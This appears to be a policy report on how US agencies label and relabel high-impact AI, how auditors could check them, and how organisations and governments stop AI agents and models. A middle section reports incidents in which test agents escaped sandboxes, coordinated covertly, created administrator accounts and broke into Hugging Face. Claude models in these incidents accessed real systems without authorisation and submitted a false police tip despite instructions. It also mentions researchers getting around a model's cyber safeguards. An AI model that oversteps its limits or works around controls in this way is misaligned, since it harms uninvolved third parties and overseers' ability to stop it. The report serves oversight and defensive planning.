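| Energy | 2 deployed, both relabelled | Changed both to not high-impact; did not reply to FedScoop |
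| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 1 deployed, after relabelling another | Had not yet met all the requirements |

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had published no update and did not reply. Justice and Homeland Security together account for over a third of the government's 445 high-impact AI uses. Justice had 114 at all stages, according to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*, and Homeland Security had more than 50.

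A funding dispute had partly shut down Homeland Security for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings rejected this as an excuse, since the department had known the deadline for a year.

VA's four withdrawn uses are the clearest sign that the deadline led an agency to stop something. They make up about 4% of the high-impact systems it had deployed, if they are not already counted in the 90. Labor did not name the uses it had paused or stopped. The use that State retired was a pilot, so it may have been exempt.

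NASA's answer is harder to reconcile with the rule. If the agency was already using its one high-impact system, it should have stopped until the independent review was complete. The EPA should also have stopped using its deployed system until it met the remaining requirements. Agencies evidently did not automatically follow OMB's instruction to stop, even when they publicly acknowledged unfinished work.

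VA has by far the most high-impact uses, with 215 across all stages (GovExec, 2026). More than half were not subject to the full deadline because they were pilots, not yet deployed or already retired. The 90 deployed systems include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast examinations. Nine fields for each deployed system make 810 answers, which could represent a year of careful testing or a few weeks of filling in forms.

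### Homeland Security's late update

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published its updated AI inventory in July, about three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes several kinds of change.

Agencies ended some uses of AI. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated, from one to five, how likely non-citizens awaiting a decision were to abscond. It also retired a résumé-screening tool it had introduced only in January, and the Coast Guard retired a system for spotting people in distress in the water. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings could only guess that the Hurricane Score had not helped as intended. These withdrawals might show that the rule is working, but they are weak evidence because the reasons for them are unknown.

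Other uses no longer fell under the rule. ICE changed the listed status of its licence plate reader from deployed to pilot, although the department had earlier said that the tool became operational in September 2025. ICE also deleted the entries about safeguards, all of which had read "in-progress". If the tool had stayed listed as deployed, ICE would have had to finish those safeguards or stop using it. ICE gave no explanation, so outsiders can't tell whether it had reduced its use of the tool or only changed the label.

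Customs and Border Protection (CBP) relabelled an identity check for travellers as not high-impact, gave no reason and deleted the information it had previously supplied about safeguards. DHS also relabelled a visa database that uses face recognition to detect fraud, but explained that officers use it as an advanced search function and that its output is not a principal basis for any decision.

The Transportation Security Administration, by contrast, raised a screening tool's label to high-impact. It described the tool's safeguards but marked an appeal process as not applicable.

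In the update, ICE also listed its translation tool, which staff use in immigration interviews, as having entered service in June 2025. The January inventory had still described the tool as not yet deployed, so for about a year the public record did not show that ICE was using it.

### Correcting a label or avoiding the rule

Some relabelling is probably correct. The Department of Energy's two uses were Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant, and Copilot Studio, a tool for building such assistants, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. An assistant that drafts emails is not a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. But the new label would be wrong if a manager started using the assistant to rank job applicants, which is easy to do with a general tool.

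Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those with a higher-risk label in 2024, 175 kept one and 32 lost it, while eight other uses gained one. Agencies may have been avoiding the rule, or they may have been applying a narrower definition in good faith. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the output was not the principal basis for a decision.

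M-25-21's wording is a little broader than that reason suggests. OMB wrote "a principal basis", so an output can be one of several for a decision, even if an official also reads the file. Yet FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, says in the article that it can be very hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis. She would ask instead whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

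Whether a use was labeled high-impact depended partly on which office filled in the form. Brookings found that ICE marked uses as not high-impact when their output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. CBP, in the same department, marked similar uses as high-impact while noting that the output was not the sole basis.

The differences between departments are even larger. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*, the Department of Health and Human Services had labeled only two of its nearly 450 AI uses high impact, compared with 59% at VA. Differences in the departments' work, such as VA running hospitals, seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

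Agencies can now more easily keep AI hiring tools outside OMB's definition of high-impact AI. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal employment policy, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the underlying record. According to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026), OPM reasons that the official's own review then justifies the decision. OPM also believes that agencies have been too cautious and that using AI alongside human judgement leads to better results.

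Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to this part, because a summary or recommendation can strongly influence who gets a job, and under OPM's reading the agency need not test the tool that produced it. The objection is strong, since professionals in the European Commission's experiment on hiring and lending followed a discriminatory system as often as a fair one. An official may sincerely but wrongly believe that a review was independent, and the agency would not find out without testing.

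According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, a revised DHS directive requires human oversight of AI only for high-impact uses. The previous version required it whenever AI contributed to significant or final decisions, and for uses that affected rights or safety. The department's chief AI officer can also waive any requirement of the revised directive, including its bans on certain uses.

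Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that the waiver power has alarmed experts. But the officer cannot use it to override law or government-wide policy, so M-25-21 still applies. The revised directive also explicitly allows officials to require that uses violating it be retired.

### What an auditor would need

The Small Business Administration's case shows that an agency's AI inventory can be incomplete. In April the agency had listed no high-impact uses, and in September its inspector general, an internal watchdog, reported that it had no process for identifying them. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) describes a pilot that was missing from the inventory and was designed to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The pilot appears to be linked to a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir.

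The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact because it could flag people's loans as fraudulent, but the agency's managers disagreed. The inspector general's case looks stronger, since fraud detection is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to improve how it identifies such uses. Auditors would need contracts and payment records, as well as the inventories, to find AI systems missing from other agencies' inventories.

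A complete entry is not much better evidence of safety. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that DHS's January inventory contained the required information. But the entries gave little detail about how well the immigration enforcement tools performed, according to *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (EconoTimes, 2026). In October, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concluded that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even minimal standards of transparency.

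Critics of the FBI's entries want to know what data trained each model, what tests the bureau ran, how often the system errs under the bureau's conditions of use and how staff check for drift, according to Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn’t keeping up*. An auditor would need all of this, along with the version tested, the error rate of the process the AI replaced and the dates of each step. If the independent reviewer commented after the system went live, or the official signed before the test results arrived, the safeguards were probably a formality.

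An auditor does not have to examine every file in this depth. Suppose an auditor picked 20 of VA's 90 deployed systems at random and found no serious fault in their tests. If 12 or more of the 90 had such a fault, the chance that the sample missed them all would be less than 4%. The auditor could therefore be 95% confident that no more than 11 of the 90 had one.

Checking a decision to relabel a use takes a different kind of evidence, because it depends on how much the AI's output influences officials. Suppose an agency uses AI to recommend which loan applications to refuse, but says its officials decide independently. It could test this on 400 applications by hiding the recommendation from officials for a randomly chosen half.

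If officials agree with the AI in 80% of cases when they can't see its recommendation and 97% when they can, the recommendation changes about one decision in six. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 11 to 23 percentage points. OMB sets no numerical threshold for when an output counts as a principal basis for a decision, but an agency would struggle to argue that this influence is minor. That argument would be much more believable if the figures were 80% and 82%.

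When an agency has withdrawn a use, the auditor needs access logs showing when staff last used the system and records of how they did the work afterwards. VA could use such logs to show that its four withdrawn systems are off. ICE could report how many number plates its reader has scanned since July, which would show whether the pilot is smaller than the operation it replaced.

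## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

In most of the cases so far, an AI system produced a score or a recommendation and a person then acted on it. When Michigan's hospital stopped its sepsis alerts, the alerts already issued could take no further action on their own. Stopping an AI agent is harder because the agent carries out the steps of a task itself. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes an agent as an AI model plus software called a harness, which connects the model to files, accounts and other software. The model chooses a step, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses the next step.

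An agent can leave behind an order, a new user account or a scheduled job that remains after the agent is stopped. Gulf News points out that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment if the agent has already sent the instruction to another system. Many copies may also be running at once, and staff may not know where they all are. In the terms of NIST's MANAGE 2.4, deactivating the model does not necessarily disengage it from the work.

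In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both found that agents running on their own models had acted outside the limits of their tests. Both companies employed specialists in controlling these models, but took weeks or months to notice some of what the agents had done.

### OpenAI's cybersecurity test

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to find and exploit a weakness in software. OpenAI uses it to measure what a model can do and to decide what safeguards the model needs before release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company ran it in July 2026 with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the trouble came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

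OpenAI staff believed that each agent was working alone in a sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer with no internet access beyond an internal service for installing software. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents found previously unknown flaws, left messages for one another and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while looking for solutions to their tasks. METR, an independent non-profit that tests AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

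The design of the test contributed to the attack. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the answer the test required. They kept going because they had read that the public version of the test also checks how an agent obtained its answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents wrote that the activity was unethical and did not take part.

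The company had several earlier chances to stop, which OpenAI sets out in its technical report:

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to the test and the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of the software service, and took it offline |
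| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 19 July | A new alert led staff to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Staff connected the agents with the break-in at Hugging Face |

The agents first reached the internet through the software service on 26 May, 54 days before the alert that finally led to a stop on 19 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before that alert, without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network, which was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, triggered the 19 July alert. Without that alert, OpenAI might have learned of its part in the attack from Hugging Face.

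The decision of 27 June is the clearest failure of control. The monitoring worked, and the responders traced the activity to the right test. But they may have thought the activity was normal, because a test of hacking ability produces activity that looks like hacking, and they apparently had no rule requiring them to stop a test when agents used an unapproved channel. The restart on 7 July had a similar fault. Staff had repaired the software service, but the leaders responsible for the response did not yet understand why the message board mattered, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

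Switching everything off took ten days. On 19 July staff began ending the tests. On 20 July they blocked ExploitGym from restarting, cut off outbound network access and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July they had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down and had locked away the model files. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July, six days after the whole family was supposed to be off, staff found another version that was little used and shut it down.

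OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June they needed a reason to stop the test, but under this rule a severe alert would have been reason enough unless they could show it was false. The company is also working on ending tests automatically when nobody answers, and on clearer rules about who may stop a run or approve a restart.

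According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitoring with knowledge of this incident, and the next incident may be different. Faster alerts would also have made little difference in June, when staff received an alert and let the test continue.

### Anthropic's tests on live websites

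On 23 July Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and stopped all such tests the same day. The review found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* concludes that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. METR is investigating these incidents under an agreement that gives it access to transcripts and staff.

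Anthropic's report of 9 October covered a different kind of failure, partly in tests that had live internet access by design. In one of these tests, the company had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. The staff relied on written instructions rather than isolation, telling the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

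On 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that the page described no suspect. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was making up sample content, not trying to deceive anyone. A detective who received the tip would still have had to treat it as a possible witness statement.

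The tip never reached a detective because the website's system marked it as spam. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and only then stopped the automated process that produced it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Anthropic told the police nine days later. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

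Other incidents in the report show that written instructions guarantee little. In another test, Anthropic told Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of each form, but it submitted several because it expected one more confirmation page. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Another model got an error from a university's public analysis tool and ran commands on the university's server to finish its calculation.

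Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that Anthropic describes most of these incidents as "persistence". The model can't complete the task as given and works around the obstacle instead of stopping. OpenAI's agents had done much the same with their unsolved tasks. Both companies are changing how they train their models, and OpenAI now rewards models for recognising that a task is impossible and stopping.

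Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and these cases much less serious than its earlier cybersecurity incidents. That seems a fair description of the damage, but the damage in Philadelphia was small because a spam filter that wasn't Anthropic's caught the tip, and the police have not explained why it did. Anthropic has since extended its suspension of live internet access to all its internal evaluations.

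### Between a realistic test and an isolated one

That suspension makes it harder to find the mistakes that a test should reveal. Haiku's mistake about confirmation pages came to light because the forms were on live websites. A developer's copy of a government form would probably have had the confirmation page that the developer expected. An isolated environment may also make it easier for a model to recognise that it is being tested. But a realistic test needs real connections, through which the agent can harm people who never agreed to take part.

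There are several arrangements between a sealed sandbox and the open internet:

| Arrangement | What it can test | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Offline copies of websites | Whole tasks, including submissions | Copies break and contain few surprises |
| Stored pages from the real web | Searching and reading | Pages go out of date, and forms lead nowhere |
| Live pages, reading only | Current pages and their errors | Some sites act as soon as a visitor opens a link, for example to unsubscribe |
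| Live sites whose owners have agreed | Whole tasks under real conditions | Few owners agree, and they have to clean up afterwards |
| Live sites, with a person approving each submission | Nearly everything | Approval becomes a routine |

OpenAI has moved most of its research towards the second arrangement. High-risk work has no direct internet access and can use, at most, a service that supplies stored pages. Other research is allowed to fetch live pages only case by case.

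Having a person approve each submission takes little time. If a test has 5,000 tasks and 400 of them end in a form, a person who spends 30 seconds on each form needs three hours and 20 minutes. A reviewer would probably have needed only one look to reject an invented murder tip. The harness or the network has to block submissions until they are approved, because Haiku submitted forms even when its instructions told it to stop first.

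Developers can also divide the work between two tests. One measures how much damage a model could do without safeguards, and it can run offline because it needs difficult targets but not real ones. The other measures how the model behaves in ordinary use, so it needs real connections but can leave the safeguards on. OpenAI's July test combined reduced safeguards with a connection to a shared service. OpenAI later found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions. Even a hundredfold reduction would not prevent every attack. If one run in ten had led to an attack before, one in a thousand still would, or 100 in 100,000 runs.

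The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several such incidents, and formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. DIGIT reports that the NCSC advises organisations to write down, before deployment, what the agent may do, the "red lines" it must not cross, and the networks and services it can reach directly or indirectly. Indirect routes are easy to forget. OpenAI's agents, for example, were not supposed to have internet access, but they could reach a service that had it. The NCSC also wants the agent's instructions to specify when it should stop and ask a person, which gives it an acceptable option when a task is impossible.

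The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which several cyber agencies wrote together, is stricter and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Many organisations will still want to use agents for riskier work, and they need a way to stop those agents.

### The steps of a stop

The NCSC advises organisations to keep an emergency shutdown that lets them rapidly "pull the plug", according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*. Ending the agent's own program may not be enough. Gulf News reports the NCSC's advice that emergency controls may also have to restrict network access and break the link between the agent and the computers that run its model. Together with what OpenAI had to do in July, this suggests seven steps:

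1. **Halt new tasks.** Staff close the queue and the schedule, and block other agents from handing over work. OpenAI had to prevent ExploitGym from starting again as well as end the runs in progress.
2. **Withdraw credentials.** These are the passwords and keys that give the agent access, including any it has found or created. The 22 administrator accounts at OpenAI could have remained usable after the agents stopped.
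3. **Cut the network paths and the link to the model.** Without the model, the agent gets no further steps. A program it has already started may keep running, so staff need to cut the network as well.
4. **Find pending actions.** Staff list everything the agent has sent to other systems that has not yet taken effect, and hold it.
5. **Repair completed actions.** They correct records, recover money and tell the people affected.
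6. **Keep records.** Staff should start preserving logs during the first step, because repairs can destroy evidence. OpenAI saved the storage of its compromised software service before rebuilding it.
7. **Decide on a restart.** A named person checks conditions that the organisation wrote down beforehand. The restart of 7 July shows what can happen when staff repair the damage without understanding the cause.

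The first three steps should take minutes, and staff shouldn't wait for proof before taking them. The second step is fast only if the agent has its own identity. If it works under an employee's account, staff have to lock out the employee too, and the logs won't show which of them did what. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends separate identities and credentials that expire automatically. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, suggests organisations ask how long it would take to replace every credential, and when they last did it "for real rather than on paper".

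For the later steps, the organisation needs people who know the work as well as the software. The NCSC had already advised in May, in a blog post reprinted by New Business, that before connecting an agent to real systems, organisations should decide who can stop it and give that person the power and the incentive to do so. With bought software, it may be unclear whether the vendor or the customer has this authority. A customer that holds the agent's credentials can withdraw them without asking the vendor, so it should try to keep control of them.

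### A payment agent stopped at 10.40

Suppose the housing association uses an agent to pay its repair contractors. One morning the agent mistakes reminder emails for new invoices. Between 9.00 and 10.40 it sends 120 payments of £400 each, 16 of them duplicates. A contractor phones to say he has been paid twice, and the finance officer stops the agent.

| State of the payment at 10.40 | Payments | Duplicates |
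|---|---|---|
| Settled | 70 | 9 |
| At the bank, for release at noon | 30 | 4 |
| In the accounting software, for sending at 2 pm | 15 | 2 |
| Sent, but no confirmation received | 5 | 1 |

If the officer only switches off the agent, the bank and the accounting software will still carry out their instructions on time. All 16 duplicates could go through, and the association would have to recover £6,400.

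The officer therefore has to deal with the 45 pending payments. Cancelling them all is quick, but it would delay money owed to 39 contractors. Checking a payment against its invoice takes about three minutes, so one person would need 90 minutes for the 30 payments at the bank and would finish at 12.10, ten minutes too late. Two people would finish those at 11.25 and have time for the other 15. An officer working alone should first ask the bank to hold the batch. Either way, the association cancels six duplicates and saves £2,400.

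The stop left the five payments unconfirmed because the officer cut the connection before the bank's replies arrived. The bank's records show that three of them settled, including the duplicate, and two never reached the bank. If someone had sent all five again, the association would have made three more wrong payments.

Ten duplicate payments have settled, so the association has £4,000 to recover. It can ask the contractors for the money back or deduct it from their next invoices. Before a restart, staff should account for all 120 payments and run the corrected agent on last month's invoices and reminders, with no connection to the bank. Preferably, someone other than the person who set up the agent should approve the restart.

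A narrower role would have prevented most of this. The agent could prepare payments and leave their release to a person, but releasing 120 payments at three minutes each would take six hours. Holding every payment for two hours before it leaves the association takes less staff time. At 10.40 all 120 would still have been pending, and staff could have cancelled all 16 duplicates. A contractor who normally waits weeks for payment would hardly notice the delay. But the hold only helps if someone discovers the fault within two hours, and Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip.

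### Stand-down drills

The association can't know how long it takes to stop an agent until it has tried. Homeland Security Newswire proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that the agent has lost access to every system and ceased all activity. Agents that work as a team should go through the drill together, because testing them individually can miss what they do as a group. The organisation should not give an agent access to its systems until the agent has passed the drill.

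That last condition is hard to meet literally, because a drill can't test removing access that an agent doesn't have. The association could get around this with a test account at its bank. It would let the agents start paying £1 invoices to accounts the association owns, order the stop when the finance staff don't expect it, and measure the minutes until the agents' last action. The staff would then list which payments had settled and which were pending, and compare their list with the bank's.

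The proposal also mentions being sure that agents will obey an order to stop. Obedience in a drill is weak evidence of this, because an agent that complies when nothing is in its way may still work around a restriction when it is stuck on a task. In a more useful drill, staff assume the agent would ignore a stop order, so they don't send one. They withdraw its credentials, cut its connections and check whether any activity continues.

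Even after 20 drills without a failure, the association could be 95% confident only that its stop fails less than about 14% of the time. The drills are probably more useful for finding ordinary faults, such as a forgotten key, than for estimating this rate. Some should take place at weekends, because OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on a Saturday or a Sunday, and Claude sent its tip to the Philadelphia police late on a Saturday night.

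## The suspension of Claude models and proposed shutdown laws

A drill that tests whether an organisation can stop its own system does not prepare the organisation for a supplier or government turning off a working system. This happened to Anthropic's customers on Friday 12 June 2026, when the company disabled two of its most capable models for everyone, three days after releasing them.

### The order of 12 June

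Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for cyberdefence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's order arrived at 5.21 pm Eastern time. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used its national security export controls. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter.

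The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

The government has not published the order or its reasons. Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* reports that the Commerce Department did not immediately answer a request for comment. Anthropic says the order resulted from a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones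 found the same weaknesses, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

If that is right, the suspension denied attackers very little. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government has published no evidence to compare with the company's. Anthropic also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

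On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on 1 July, nearly 19 days after switching it off. Customers who used the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited longer. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

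Fable came back with a new filter, which Anthropic had trained to block the reported technique. It does so in over 99% of cases, but it also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead. A deployer that had tested Fable in its first three days would have had to test it again.

### What customers faced

The disruption was probably milder than it could have been, because few organisations can have built much on a model in three days and Anthropic's other models kept running. An order against a model that had been in use for a year, or against everything a supplier sells, would be much more disruptive.

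Some companies may have depended on Fable without choosing it, because their software automatically adopts a supplier's latest model. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for the model in internal tools, customer systems and test environments, and to check what each one does when the model doesn't respond. It also warned that a US company could itself breach the export rules if its software passed a foreign employee's request to a controlled model.

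Suppose the housing association's repair sorter had relied on such a model. The order would have arrived at 10.21 on a Friday night in Britain. At the usual 900 requests a week, about 310 would have been waiting unsorted by nine on Monday morning, around six of them urgent. If sorting a request by hand takes three minutes and only two of the original four staff remain, they would need almost eight hours to sort them all, and a report of a gas leak near the bottom of the pile would wait until late on Monday afternoon.

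A keyword search would bring most such messages to the top within a minute, but only if someone is on duty at the weekend to run it.

### What a fallback requires

The association first needs a list of the work that depends on the model. This is hard to compile because the association bought a sorter and may never have asked which model it uses. The contractor's route planner may use the same model. For each item, the association should note how long the work can wait, perhaps an hour for repair requests and a month for a summary to the board.

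A second supplier is the obvious insurance, but its product may run on the same model as the first. It may also share the same legal risk. In the month that Anthropic's models were off, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. What the association should keep in reserve therefore depends on what it expects to lose:

| What goes off | Older model, same supplier | Second supplier's hosted model | Model on the association's own computers |
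|---|---|---|---|
| One new model, as in June | Available | Available, if it is a different model | Available |
| Everything from one supplier | Off | Available, if it doesn't depend on the first supplier | Available |
| The newest models of all US suppliers | Available | Available only if older or foreign | Available |
| The internet connection | Off | Off | Available |

Running a model on the association's own computers looks best in the table, but it would require suitable hardware and someone who can maintain it. Whichever backup the association chooses, it should run the same stored messages through both systems before it needs the backup, because two systems with similar overall accuracy can miss different reports of gas leaks.

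Staff are the last fallback, and they may get out of practice, as some doctors in the colonoscopy studies seem to have done. Sorting by hand one day a month would mean about 130 requests and six and a half hours of work, which is a modest amount of time for finding out whether staff can still do it.

The contract matters most in the days before and after a model becomes unavailable. The association should ask for notice before the supplier changes the model, the right to stay on an older version, and a copy of its own settings and past results in a form that another system can read. Compensation is less useful, because a supplier obeying a government order will probably not owe any, and money would not get the requests sorted.

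All of this can still fail in ways that only a rehearsal would reveal. The association could disconnect the sorter on an ordinary weekday, move the work first to the second system and then to staff, and measure how long an urgent message takes to reach a repair crew. It should also practise reconnecting the sorter, because the restored model may behave differently.

No law requires organisations to go this far. Perez finds that US continuity rules for health records, the electricity grid and banks require plans for emergencies and recovery, but not the ability to provide the service without AI. He proposes requiring organisations to maintain a defined minimum level of service, such as enough to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing. That seems more realistic than requiring hospitals and utilities to maintain a complete backup operation.

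### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Anthropic could switch off its models within hours, but it disputed the evidence and the process. Perez also investigated how often harmful AI systems have been stopped, and what was missing when they were not. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. From the 1,480 incidents recorded by May 2026, he set aside 80 for developing his method and removed 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

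Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classified every incident separately. Perez resolved their disagreements with rules he had fixed in advance, and decided some of the hard cases himself. The models first recorded what had stopped the system, if anything. Then they judged whether a stop had been available, meaning that someone could have activated it with a switch or a legal power. If a stop was possible but not available, Perez recorded whether legal authority or technology was missing.

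| What happened | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 | 20% |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 | 28% |
| A stop was possible, but the authority was missing | 506 | 42% |
| A stop was possible, but the technology was missing | 126 | 10% |

Nothing stopped the system in 80% of the incidents, but only 52% lacked a usable stop. Perez did not consider a stop impossible in principle in any incident. When a system was stopped, it was usually by an institution. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a halt in 58 and courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off access in 34. A technical cut-off inside the system worked in only 32.

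The 80% is not a failure rate for stop buttons, because the database collects things that went wrong, and a system that somebody stops in time often never enters it. Perez acknowledges this. His definition also raises the figure, because it does not count withdrawing a system after the harm is complete as a stop. This rule seems hard to apply consistently. Perez counts a stop when Uber suspended its self-driving tests after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian, but not when a Californian shopping mall took its robots out of service within days of a security robot hitting a small child there in 2016.

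Before Perez resolved their differences, the two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what, if anything, had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five of them. The finding that most systems kept running is still fairly robust, since 83% of the 677 incidents that both models classified identically had no stop.

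The finding about authority is much weaker, because whether the main problem is law or engineering depends largely on how one classifies deepfakes. Perez had told the models to treat deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as a legal gap, on the ground that a duty to remove it was missing. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If those cases counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share of the missing stops would fall from 80% to 41%.

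For AI agents, the result is the opposite and does not depend on deepfakes. In 30 of the 35 incidents where people had no usable way to stop an autonomous system, the missing part was technical. Most of these systems were vehicles and robots, and six were software agents. The data also end before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Who may order a stop

Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that seven contain a binding requirement about stopping an AI system. None of the seven specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. The table compares three of them with the June order and American proposals.

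| Measure | Who may order a stop, and when | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Commerce Department, on national security grounds | Used in June 2026, lifted after 18 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Secretary of Homeland Security, after a defined incident | Introduced July 2026; sent to a House subcommittee |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (US) | Nobody; NIST would write standards | Introduced September 2026 |
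| S.B. 1047 (California) | No new power to order a stop; developers would have had to be able to carry out a full shutdown | Vetoed September 2024 |
| Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization (South Korea) | Head of any central government agency, to prevent imminent harm to life or body | In force |
| Law on Artificial Intelligence (Vietnam) | The responsible state agency, after a serious incident | In force since March 2026 |
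| AI Act (EU) | European Commission, which can have a general-purpose model withdrawn from the market | In force |

The AI Act's stop button for high-risk systems is a separate matter, and no public authority has the power to press it.

The most detailed American proposal is the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

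The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". Such incidents include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, hiding what it does from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills ten or more people or causes $100 million in damage. The company would have to preserve the model, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

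A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. An answer would be due within five days, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could then go to court. The bill provides no appeal for customers and doesn't limit how long an order may last.

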